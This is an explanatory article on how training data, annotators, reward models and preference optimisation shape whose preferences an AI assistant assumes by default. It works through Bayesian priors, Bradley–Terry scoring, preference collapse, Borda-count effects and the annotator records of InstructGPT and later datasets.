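# How annotators and training data shape whose preferences an AI assistant assumes

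## How an assistant comes to assume what people want

Companies make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by taking a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting its next word, and training it further to answer requests. Requests rarely contain everything a good answer depends on. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the message "I'm struggling with a loss". One user who sends it might want a reply that mentions faith, while another might prefer to hear, in secular terms, that healing takes time. Neither has mentioned religion, so the assistant must guess. An assistant's *default preference assumption* is what it treats as wanted when the user has not said. Its usual guess shows which kind of user it treats as typical.

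*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) uses E for what the user states and I for the unstated things that the ideal answer also depends on. The assistant receives only E and has to estimate I, either by inferring it or by asking. An assistant that answers the grieving user right away, in whatever terms, has already estimated I from what it learned in training.

### Where people's preferences enter

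Training runs in stages, each starting from the model the previous one produced. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word in a *pretraining corpus*, a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody marks any continuation as good or bad, and the model learns which continuations are common. If most condolences in the corpus are secular, a secular condolence becomes more probable than a religious one. The model therefore picks up the preferences of the people who wrote the text, roughly in proportion to how much they wrote and how much of it the developer kept. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but has had little or no practice as an assistant.

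Few developers publish what went into each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were then trained on a further 100 billion tokens, chosen mainly to improve mathematics, coding and general knowledge. This text already included some instructions with answers, so the line between a base model and an assistant is less sharp than it sounds.

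The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. The people who send the prompts determine the *prompt mix*, the distribution of topics, tasks and languages that the model practises on. The people who write the answers show the model what a good reply looks like. Traditionally these writers are *annotators*, people whom a developer pays or recruits to write, rate or compare answers for training. If an annotator answers a message about bereavement with a prayer, the model learns to do the same. If the mix contains no messages about bereavement, the model's way of responding to bereaved people has to come from what it learned from other examples.

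Another model now often writes the answers an assistant is trained on. For the version of Olmo 3 meant for ordinary chat, Ettinger and colleagues drew about 302,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Where the existing answers came from older OpenAI models, they replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1, a newer one. The prompts reflect the concerns of the people who happened to use those chatbots, and the answers reflect whatever defaults OpenAI's own training had produced. Some annotator's preferences probably still shaped those answers indirectly, but Olmo 3's developers couldn't see what they were.

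Imitation requires someone to write the right answer. For many requests, recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, and writing a formula for what makes an answer good is harder still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts language with games, where the score is a natural measure of success. It traces the line of work that replaced hand-written measures with human comparisons back to 2017. The developer collects several *candidate answers* to a prompt and asks a *rater*, an annotator who only judges answers, which is best. The recorded choices are *preference data*. A rater's religion, patience and taste in prose can all affect the choice. The candidates can too, because a rater who sees two secular condolences cannot show a preference for a religious one.

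Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use the preference data to train a *reward model* that scores new answers in the raters' place. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it as a separate network that learns to predict human preferences from thousands of ranked comparisons. The last stage, *preference optimisation*, makes the assistant more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. One method, reinforcement learning, scores the model's answers and shifts the model towards those that score well. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model directly from the comparisons and needs no reward model. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, which tends to preserve some of the behaviour learned in pretraining. The Olmo developers dropped that penalty to allow larger changes.

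The name of this stage is a poor guide to whether human taste shaped it. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues made their preference pairs by taking the "preferred" answer from a large model and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model of the same family, without asking a rater to choose between them. In a later stage, a language model scored replies to open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. The small models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), another open family, get a brief round of preference optimisation only to stop them from repeating themselves in loops. Such training could leave the assistant's assumptions about condolence largely unchanged from SFT.

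Developers' own preferences enter throughout, since they choose the corpus, the prompts, the raters and the instructions that the raters follow. Some of these choices are openly about values. For example, the Olmo team filtered out example answers whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Other choices are set out in a written charter. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses these principles during training to critique and revise its own answers, so human feedback is no longer the only guide. Under the constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want. To follow this sensible advice, a model needs some estimate of what people usually want, which the instruction does not supply.

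### Why a lopsided guess is hard to correct

An assistant does not have to stay with its opening guess. Over a conversation it should learn what this particular user wants, and how fast it can learn depends on how concentrated its assumptions were to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dependence exact:

P(secular | hint) = P(hint | secular) P(secular) / [P(hint | secular) P(secular) + P(hint | religious) P(religious)]

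P(secular) is the probability, before any hint, that the user wants a secular reply. Suppose one assistant starts at 95:5 in favour of secular and another at 60:40. The user then adds that the funeral was in a church. This is only a hint, because plenty of people with no religion attend church funerals. Suppose users who want a religious reply are three times as likely to mention it as users who want a secular one. The 95:5 assistant now puts the probability of the secular reading at 95 / (95 + 5 × 3), or about 86%. The 60:40 assistant puts it at 60 / (60 + 40 × 3), or about 33%, so it switches to a religious reply. The table extends the calculation to further hints of the same strength, each independent of the others.

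| Starting split (secular : religious) | After one hint | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95:5 | 86% secular | 68% secular | 41% secular |
| 60:40 | 33% secular | 14% secular | 5% secular |

Before the hint, both assistants would have given the same secular answer if each had acted on the more likely reading, so a test of first replies alone could not distinguish them.

Whether the firmer assumption is a fault depends on who the users are. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users want a secular reply and 400 want a religious one, and the hint appears in 10% of the first group's messages and 30% of the second's. Then 180 people give the hint, and 120 of them want a religious reply. The 95:5 assistant fails all 120, while the 60:40 assistant fails the other 60. But if the 1,000 users were divided 950 to 50, the hint would come from 95 users who want a secular reply and 15 who want a religious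 one, and keeping the secular assumption would be right. The harm comes from assuming that users' preferences are more concentrated than they are. There is some reason to expect that kind of error. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four leading models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies, and found that the models severely underestimated how much the societies differ. Estimating a society's norms is a different task from guessing what one user wants, so the result is only suggestive.

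Concentration also affects whether asking a clarifying question seems worthwhile. Suppose a question is a fifth as bad for the user as a wrong reply. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 20%. The 60:40 assistant should ask at the outset, when that chance is 40%, and again after the hint, when it is 33%. The 95:5 assistant estimates a 5% chance of error at first and 14% after the hint, so it never asks. Asking doesn't guarantee a good result, either. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five models as shopping assistants. All scored highly when they were given the customer's full preferences, but none did as well in conversation with customers who were still working out what they wanted.

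A firm assumption can be impossible to correct when a person has only one move to show what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study assistance games, mathematical models in which a person knows the goal and a robot has to infer it from what the person does. In their example, the two build one of two shapes out of blocks. Even the person's most informative move is only twice as likely under the right shape as under the wrong one. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its probability on the wrong shape, that move cannot bring it below one half, and the robot finishes the wrong structure whatever the person does. Their solution is a robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal from someone who knows the robot is watching. One move is then enough to identify the right shape, whatever probabilities the robot started with. A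 person in conversation can correct an assistant more easily, by writing "I'm religious", but the lopsided assumption means that this user has to say so when a secular user does not.

Statisticians call the split before any evidence a *prior*. For an assistant, the word describes behaviour, and the network need not store the numbers 95 and 5 anywhere. *Embers of autoregression* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to explain why we should expect this behaviour. The most probable output for an input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output), so when several outputs fit, the model will lean towards those that were more probable beforehand. Real models follow the rule only loosely. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) points out that their predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt, which should not affect a true Bayesian predictor.

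A model can also contain an estimate of what a user wants without reliably acting on it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer from earlier choices. One model, fine-tuned on users' actual choices, agreed with an ideal Bayesian calculation 69% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers could read an estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity, but overwriting that estimate did not reliably change the recommendations to match. A second model, fine-tuned on the Bayesian calculation's own recommendations, agreed 84% of the time and made partial use of its internal estimate. An assistant's "prior" is therefore a safe summary of how it responds to hints, but may not describe the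 mechanism behind those responses.

### Reflecting, serving and deserving

Discussions of bias in assistants often conflate three questions. Whose preferences does a model reflect when it has no information about the user? Can it serve people with other preferences when told who they are or what they want? Whose preferences should it reflect?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) defines two terms that later work has kept. *Representativeness* is how closely a model's distribution of answers to survey questions matches that of a given population. *Steering* means prompting the model to answer as a member of a named group would. A model whose default answers represent a group poorly can still be steered to match it better, as Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) show in *The Culture Within*. They gave three fairly small models everyday situations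 from 75 countries, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present (in Indonesia, the custom is to open it later). When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Much of the gap therefore came from the models' defaults, since they could give advice that fit local custom more often when told the country.

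An assistant that readily follows cues can also follow false ones. When the prompt paired a country with a false account of its customs, all three models gave the right advice less often than when they had no information. An assistant that does whatever the latest description of a group suggests is easy to steer, but it may still serve members of that group badly.

Neither kind of measurement settles whose preferences a model should reflect. Santurkar and colleagues say that matching a population's opinions exactly may be undesirable, since populations include people with racist views, and that on a subject like abortion no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans. One argument for defaults that follow the majority is that they spare the most people from explaining themselves, but the same minority then has to explain itself every time. Research on *pluralistic alignment*,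 which means training or designing assistants to serve people whose values differ, starts from this difficulty.

Knowing exactly how many users are religious would not settle how an assistant should reply to the grieving message. A religious user might find a secular condolence thin but kind, while an unbeliever might find a prayer intrusive. If so, a secular default could be the better choice even where most users are religious, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each reaction.

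## What training on pooled judgments does in theory

In most preference optimisation, the developer puts all the raters' choices into one dataset, fits a single set of scores to it, and trains the assistant towards answers that score highly. The mathematics of these steps determines how much weight each person's reaction gets, without anyone making an explicit decision about it.

Suppose raters compare two replies to "I'm struggling with a loss", a secular one (A) and one that mentions faith (B). 70% of the raters choose A nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose it one time in ten. The dataset records each choice but not which group the rater belongs to. Across the pool, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons.

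### From choices to a trained model

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the reward (the score) of answer A to that prompt, and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With two answers, those are the scores that reproduce the pooled rate, so the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B) is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. (The rate and the gap look alike only by coincidence.)

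The developer then trains the assistant to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π stands for the model in training, and π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. π_ref is the *reference model*, the model as it stood when this stage began, usually after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers that the new model gives. β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method on the known solution to this problem:

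π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That requires r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the base policy while "exponentially tilting it by the reward".

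In this convention, a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Some papers use the inverse. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses exp(β · r), so a larger β moves the model further from its starting point.

For two answers, Z(x) cancels and the result is short:

trained odds of A = reference odds of A × (pooled odds of A)^(1/β)

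The pooled odds are 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the trained model gives A at odds of 1.94 to the tenth power, about 760 to 1. The table shows these odds for different pools, reference models and values of β.

| Raters who favour A | Pooled rate for A | Reference odds (A : B) | β | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 1 : 1 | 1 | 66% |
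| 70% | 66% | 1 : 1 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 40% | 42% | 1 : 1 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 40% | 42% | 19 : 1 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 40% | 42% | 19 : 1 | 0.1 | 43% |

Pooling hides the raters' disagreement before this training starts. If every rater had a mild, uncertain preference for A and chose it 66% of the time, the reward scores and the resulting assistant would be the same as they are with a divided population.

Optimisation then amplifies the majority's preference. The 30% who nearly always choose B get it in about one in 760 replies. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, where minority preferences almost disappear. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model method described above.) It points out that with no KL penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough to make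 the model give only the majority's answer. The model's answers match the raters' shares only if β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer.

Matching may not be the right goal. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time. Even on a matter of taste, matching satisfies fewer users. If users choose as the raters do, always giving A satisfies 66% of them, while giving A 66% of the time satisfies 0.66² + 0.34², or about 55%. An assistant that doesn't know who is asking therefore does better on average by sharpening. But sharpening always fails the same minority, and it makes the trained odds greatly overstate how many people want A. If those odds act as the assistant's prior, a hint that people who want B are three times as likely to give lowers the odds for A only from 760 to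 1 to 253 to 1.

A lean in the reference model, whether from pretraining or SFT, can also survive a change of raters. Suppose the reference model favours A by 19 to 1 and β is 0.5. The trained model gives A about 99% of the time with the original pool, and still 91% of the time with a new pool in which 60% favour B. With this reference model and the new pool, A stays the more likely answer whenever β is above about 0.11. The lean may also enter through the reward, since developers usually build reward models from language models, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the values of the language models they were built from.

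Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which in theory restores 66% whatever the reference model's lean. In practice, their first version produced unnatural text, so they applied the bonus only to answers that were already reasonably likely under the reference model. This excludes answers that the reference model almost never gives. On Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the average divergence between the trained model's choices and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57.

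### Borda counts and average welfare

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's religion or the instructions the rater followed. They proved that, when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by *Borda count*, which here means an answer's average rate of winning against the others. In an election, a Borda count gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

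The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all candidates, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins, summed over its rivals, equal its observed wins, ignoring a small correction that keeps scores from growing without limit. Because predicted wins rise with an answer's score, the answer with the most observed wins has the highest score.

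The answer that people prefer most often may not be the one that does the most good. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off students on university admissions. Most feedback favours answers without information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

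An example with three answers, from the same paper's proofs, shows that the answer most raters prefer can lose. Call the answers P, Q and R. Of the raters, 60% value P at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value Q at 3, while the other 10%, who all value P at 0, value Q at 1. Everyone values R at 2. Given two answers, each rater chooses the one they value more.

| | Average value | Beats P | Beats Q | Beats R | Average win rate |
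|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| R | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

P has more than twice the average value of either rival and beats both head to head, but Q gets the highest score because it beats R more reliably than P does. Voting theorists call P a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other in a direct contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such options among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda.

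If R had never been among the candidates, P would have won. The outcome therefore depends on which answers the developer happened to offer, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups who disagree about two answers. Raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two. Those two were almost tied, at 50.2% to 49.8%, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but gives little indication of how often reversals happen. The paper also simulates preferences from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda winner was an option that each political group ranked second or third. This shows how an assistant's default can settle on an answer that few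 people actively want. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as a candidate produced a different winner.

Even a better method could not, in general, recover average welfare from the same choices. If half the raters value an answer at 3 and half at −1, and everyone values its rival at 0, the answer has the higher average value. If the raters' values for the answer are instead 1 and −3, the rival has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that both populations produce the same data, an even split, so no algorithm can tell them apart.

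If raters choose probabilistically, as Bradley and Terry assumed, their consistency carries some information about strength of feeling, but pooling compresses it. In the earlier 70/30 pool, if the minority instead chooses B 999 times in 1,000, their own reward gap is 6.9 in favour of B, against the majority's 2.2 in favour of A. Weighted by group size, B comes out ahead, by 2.07 to 1.54, yet the pooled rate for A falls only from 66% to 63%. The weighted comparison assumes that one rater's unit of reward is worth the same as another's, and that consistency reflects how much an answer matters to a rater, though a rater could choose B every time and care very little.

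Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, keep those assumptions and study how large the loss can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Their β measures the sharpness of users' choices and is written here as s, to distinguish it from the two earlier uses of β. At s = 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (s/2)(1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s), which is about 2.5 at s = 5. RLHF without a KL penalty has a strictly worse guarantee, though never worse than the square of that bound, about 6.4. With the penalty, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially in s. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model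 whose answers are preferred at least half the time against those of any other model within the same distance of the reference model. It achieves the 2.5 bound in every setting they studied. These worst cases are constructed, and ordinary training data may produce far less distortion.

The Borda rule also has some advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. They also warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. The Borda rule guards against this by capping each person's influence.

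The same researchers found hidden context in a real dataset from Anthropic. In one half, raters had judged which reply was more helpful, and in the other, which was more harmless. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into a harmful reply. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness half 4%, and one trained on both 25%. Their alternative reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number, revealed the conflict between the two halves without labels showing which half each judgment came from.

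### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that no single reward can represent a divided population. They compare the reward model's parameters fitted to the whole pool, φ*, with those fitted to one group u alone, φ_u*, and prove that

‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

η(u) is the group's share of the feedback, D is a limit on the size of the numerical features by which the reward model represents answers, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the 30% minority, ε(1 − η(u)) is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is exactly the distance between the pooled rate of 66% and the minority's own 10%. For the majority it is 0.24, the distance from 66% to 90%. The smaller and more unusual a group is, the further the pooled score has to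 be from its own. A second theorem turns this mismatch into a minimum loss of reward for the group when it gets an assistant trained on the pool instead of one trained for it.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It means that no single score can fit everyone, but an assistant could still be acceptable to everyone, for example by asking a question or finding a reply that both groups like.

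Their remedy first sorts raters into groups, using an algorithm that alternates between assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to its members' choices. This requires records of which choices came from the same rater. Training then maximises the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest, with the usual KL penalty. In the example, if each group's favourite answer has a reward of 2.2 and its other answer 0, a reference model that gives A and B half the time each produces an assistant that does the same. This would hold even if the minority were 1% of raters.

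The even split depends on where each group's scale begins, which cannot be inferred from comparisons. Adding 5 to both of the minority's scores leaves its choices unchanged under Bradley–Terry, but the majority is now always the worse-off group, so training favours A. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards rank answers the same way for every set of scores consistent with the choices. They favour the plain average but acknowledge that learning it requires information about the annotators that pooled data lacks.

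In the experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to play raters from two groups with different tastes. With equal numbers from each group, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. With a ten-to-one split, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. They then compared trained assistants with the original model on 50 prompts, again with GPT-4 as judge. The max-min assistant won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. Assistants trained with a single reward model won 55% and 45% when the pool was ten to one, and 56% and 52% when it was even, so balancing the pool would have achieved part of the gain. In an earlier test with GPT-2, an 80% majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The max-min model wrote reviews that were both, but that conflict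 is easier to settle than one over whether a reply mentions faith, where no reply can satisfy both groups.

### Prompts and candidate answers

So far every rater has answered the same prompt. Real preference data covers many, and the reward model learns from all of them by minimising one average:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the Bradley–Terry formula written in terms of the gap, z. Each record contributes one term, so if 10 records in 1,000 concern bereavement, they supply 1% of the terms.

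For an ideal model, the weight given to each prompt in training would not matter. Shirali and colleagues note that averaging the training objective over prompts leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged, because each prompt has its own best solution. The weights matter when a model treats different prompts alike. Suppose raters prefer the secular style in 90% of comparisons on 990 prompts asking for everyday advice, but in only 30% of comparisons on 10 prompts about grief. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt will fit the combined rate of 89%, and the assistant will answer people who are grieving in the same style as everyone else. A reward model that distinguishes them perfectly will learn the 30% rate for grief. Real reward models fall somewhere between, and the rarer the topic, the less a mistake on it adds to the training loss.

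The choice of candidate answers puts a stricter limit on what the reward model can learn. Each term of the loss contains only the scores of the two answers being compared. If no candidate contains a prayer, no term contains the score of an answer with one, so every possible value of that score fits the data equally well, even if the raters wanted a prayer. The score then depends on how closely the answer resembles other answers and on the model from which the developer built the reward model.

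In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both candidates come from the SFT model, so the reference model's lean also affects which pairs raters see. If that model gives secular replies 95% of the time, about 90% of pairs contain two secular replies, and fewer than 10% offer a choice between A and B. A rater who wants B can express that preference only in those pairs.

With a small β, this can matter more than the multiplication by reference odds. Consider an answer that starts at a million to one against. At β = 0.1, it needs a reward advantage of only 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4, to reach even odds. Raters who chose it 80% of the time would give it that advantage, but it would appear in only about one pair in 500,000. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero however much raters would have liked it. For DPO, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026)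 adds that the implied reward of such an answer is undefined, and that the implied reward is poorly calibrated when the reference probability is merely small. How much real candidate sets leave out is an empirical question, discussed later.

### Where the assumptions fail

Raters get tired, misread and guess. If a fifth of all judgments in the 70/30 pool were coin flips, the pooled rate would fall from 66% to 63% and the trained odds from 760:1 to about 190:1, but the same answer would still win. Noise can do more harm when it affects one group more than the other. In the 40/60 pool, suppose half the judgments by raters who favour B are coin flips, perhaps because those raters are working in a second language. They now choose A 30% of the time, which raises the pooled rate for A from 42% to 54%. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the assistant then gives A 83% of the time instead of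 4%, even though a majority of the raters still favours B.

The closed form describes the result of perfect optimisation, but training usually stops before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but does not change the target. Reinforcement learning on a reward model and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that their results differ in practice. On the same preference data, a standard reinforcement-learning method made a model's answers about climate change 20 percentage points more supportive. DPO made them only 1 point more supportive and raised the share of opposing answers by 10 points. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which training pushes an assistant's values than to the values it ends up with.

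That pressure can also be close to zero. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets often expressed nearly the same values, and that preference optimisation seldom changed the stances that SFT had set. If both candidates in the example are secular, the raters may be choosing the clearer or longer one. The reward gap then measures clarity or length, and the odds of A against B stay close to the reference model's.

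Finally, "answer A" stands for thousands of different texts, and the two-answer formula works for whole classes of reply only if every text in a class has the same reward. The reference odds between individual texts are often extreme. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from their models, the reference model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability, possibly because a text's probability shrinks with every added word. The reward model must also score texts that no rater has seen, on prompts that no rater has answered. Gölz and colleagues explicitly set that problem aside and analyse one prompt at a time, but it is hard to ignore when studying an assistant's defaults, because most of what users ask was never in the preference data.

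## What the records show about annotators and prompts

The raters in the examples so far were invented. The best-documented real raters worked on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came out shortly before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains whom OpenAI hired, what it told them to do and where it got the prompts. Developers have published much less of this information about the assistants people use today, so outsiders' understanding of annotators still depends heavily on this group of about 40 people.

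### The people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI found annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the training-data supplier Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers checked both against their own judgments. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these replies out of 7. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and an average score of 6. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, and considered their answers when choosing annotators.

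Comparing applicants' answers with the designers' own makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, which is one of the roles *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes. It also means that people who consistently disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good reply were less likely to be hired.

Nineteen of the annotators, roughly half the team, answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% (four people) each, followed by American at 17%. More than half of the respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian, probably because the survey offered Bangladeshis no South Asian option. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education but not religion, so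 they do not show how many annotators would have welcomed a condolence that mentions faith.

The researchers' preferences entered through their written instructions and through a shared chat room, where they answered annotators' questions. Some instructions covered what to assume. For the final evaluation, for example, the researchers told annotators that "football" shouldn't mean American football, and that a good answer doesn't invent context the user hasn't given. In borderline cases, annotators were to pick the reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but reversed that order for the final evaluation.

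Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that the reward model learned from this to favour hedging in general. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers did not test their explanation, but if it is right, the hedging came from the instructions they wrote, even though it looks like the annotators' own caution.

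The annotators also wrote 89% of the roughly 12,700 prompts used for SFT, although OpenAI often turned one prompt into several by changing the worked examples attached to it. Customers supplied 80% of the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model and all of the 31,000 used in reinforcement learning. They entered them in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out its models. For most of the project, these customers had been admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

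Annotators had to infer what a customer wanted from the text of the prompt alone. OpenAI told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. This was reasonable, since a guess about a baffling request is of little use, but it removed some of the requests where an assistant most needs to make a good assumption or ask a clarifying question. Annotators still marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

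Ouyang and colleagues conclude that they aligned the model to the preferences of their annotators, themselves and, through the prompts, OpenAI's customers. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source. They also report that annotators agreed only 73% of the time. To save money, they had only one person judge most comparisons, so it is usually unknown whether a second annotator would have chosen differently.

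To see whether the results depended on these annotators, OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, its base model, about as often as the first group did. In another test, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in those four groups with 72% accuracy, and the choices of the fifth group with 70% accuracy. This suggests they had learned more than individual quirks. But everyone in both tests came from the same labour market, and people don't need to share any particular values to prefer InstructGPT to a model that often failed to follow the request.

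These records show who took part but cannot show what effect those people had, because OpenAI did not train a second InstructGPT on the judgments of a different group, such as 40 retired Brazilians. If the model's replies turned out to suit young graduates best, the cause could be the annotators, the researchers' instructions, the customers' prompts or the text OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

### How later datasets compare

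The table compares InstructGPT with four preference datasets that other groups have since released with some documentation. The first is the Anthropic dataset in which Siththaranjan and colleagues found hidden context. The second, OpenAssistant, is an open multilingual dataset from 2023. For the third, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people around the world to rate live conversations with 21 models. The fourth is Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta. Their paper also supplies the details for Anthropic's data and OpenAssistant, and a dash marks a detail missing from their comparison.

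| Dataset | Annotators | Countries | Languages | Demographic balancing | Annotators per prompt | Can users of the data tell individuals apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 | 10 nationalities among survey respondents | over 96% English | none | mostly 1 | only within OpenAI |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | 115 | – | English | none | 1 | no |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | – | – | mostly English and Spanish | none | – | – |
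| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | born in 75 | 99% English | UK and US samples only | 1 | yes |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | 5 | five; 66% of comparisons not in English | a subset of 2,215 people, across all 5 countries | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts | yes |

Having fewer annotators also gives each one more influence. Anthropic's 115 annotators made 169,352 comparisons, an average of about 1,470 each, compared with about 65 in Community Alignment and 18 in PRISM. One unusual annotator can therefore affect Anthropic's data far more than they could affect either of the later datasets. InstructGPT's method concentrated influence further because annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and one ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

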